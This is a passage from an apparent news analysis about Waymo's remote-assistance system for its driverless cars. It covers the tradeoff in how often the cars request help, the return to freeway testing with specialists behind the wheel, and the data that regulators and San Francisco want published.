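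Making the software send requests more readily would catch more of those 20 cases, but would also produce more unnecessary requests and longer queues in an emergency. For now, Waymo has returned to testing its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel to monitor them.

To judge whether remote assistance is adequate, regulators would need to know how long cars wait for answers, how often the answers are wrong, and how often a car makes a serious mistake without sending a request. Waymo argues that the number of requests reveals little, since its software resolves most of them on its own, and that detailed figures would help competitors. The first argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to waiting times or wrong answers. San Francisco has asked the state to publish the number, length and location of stops so the city can plan for the next emergency.
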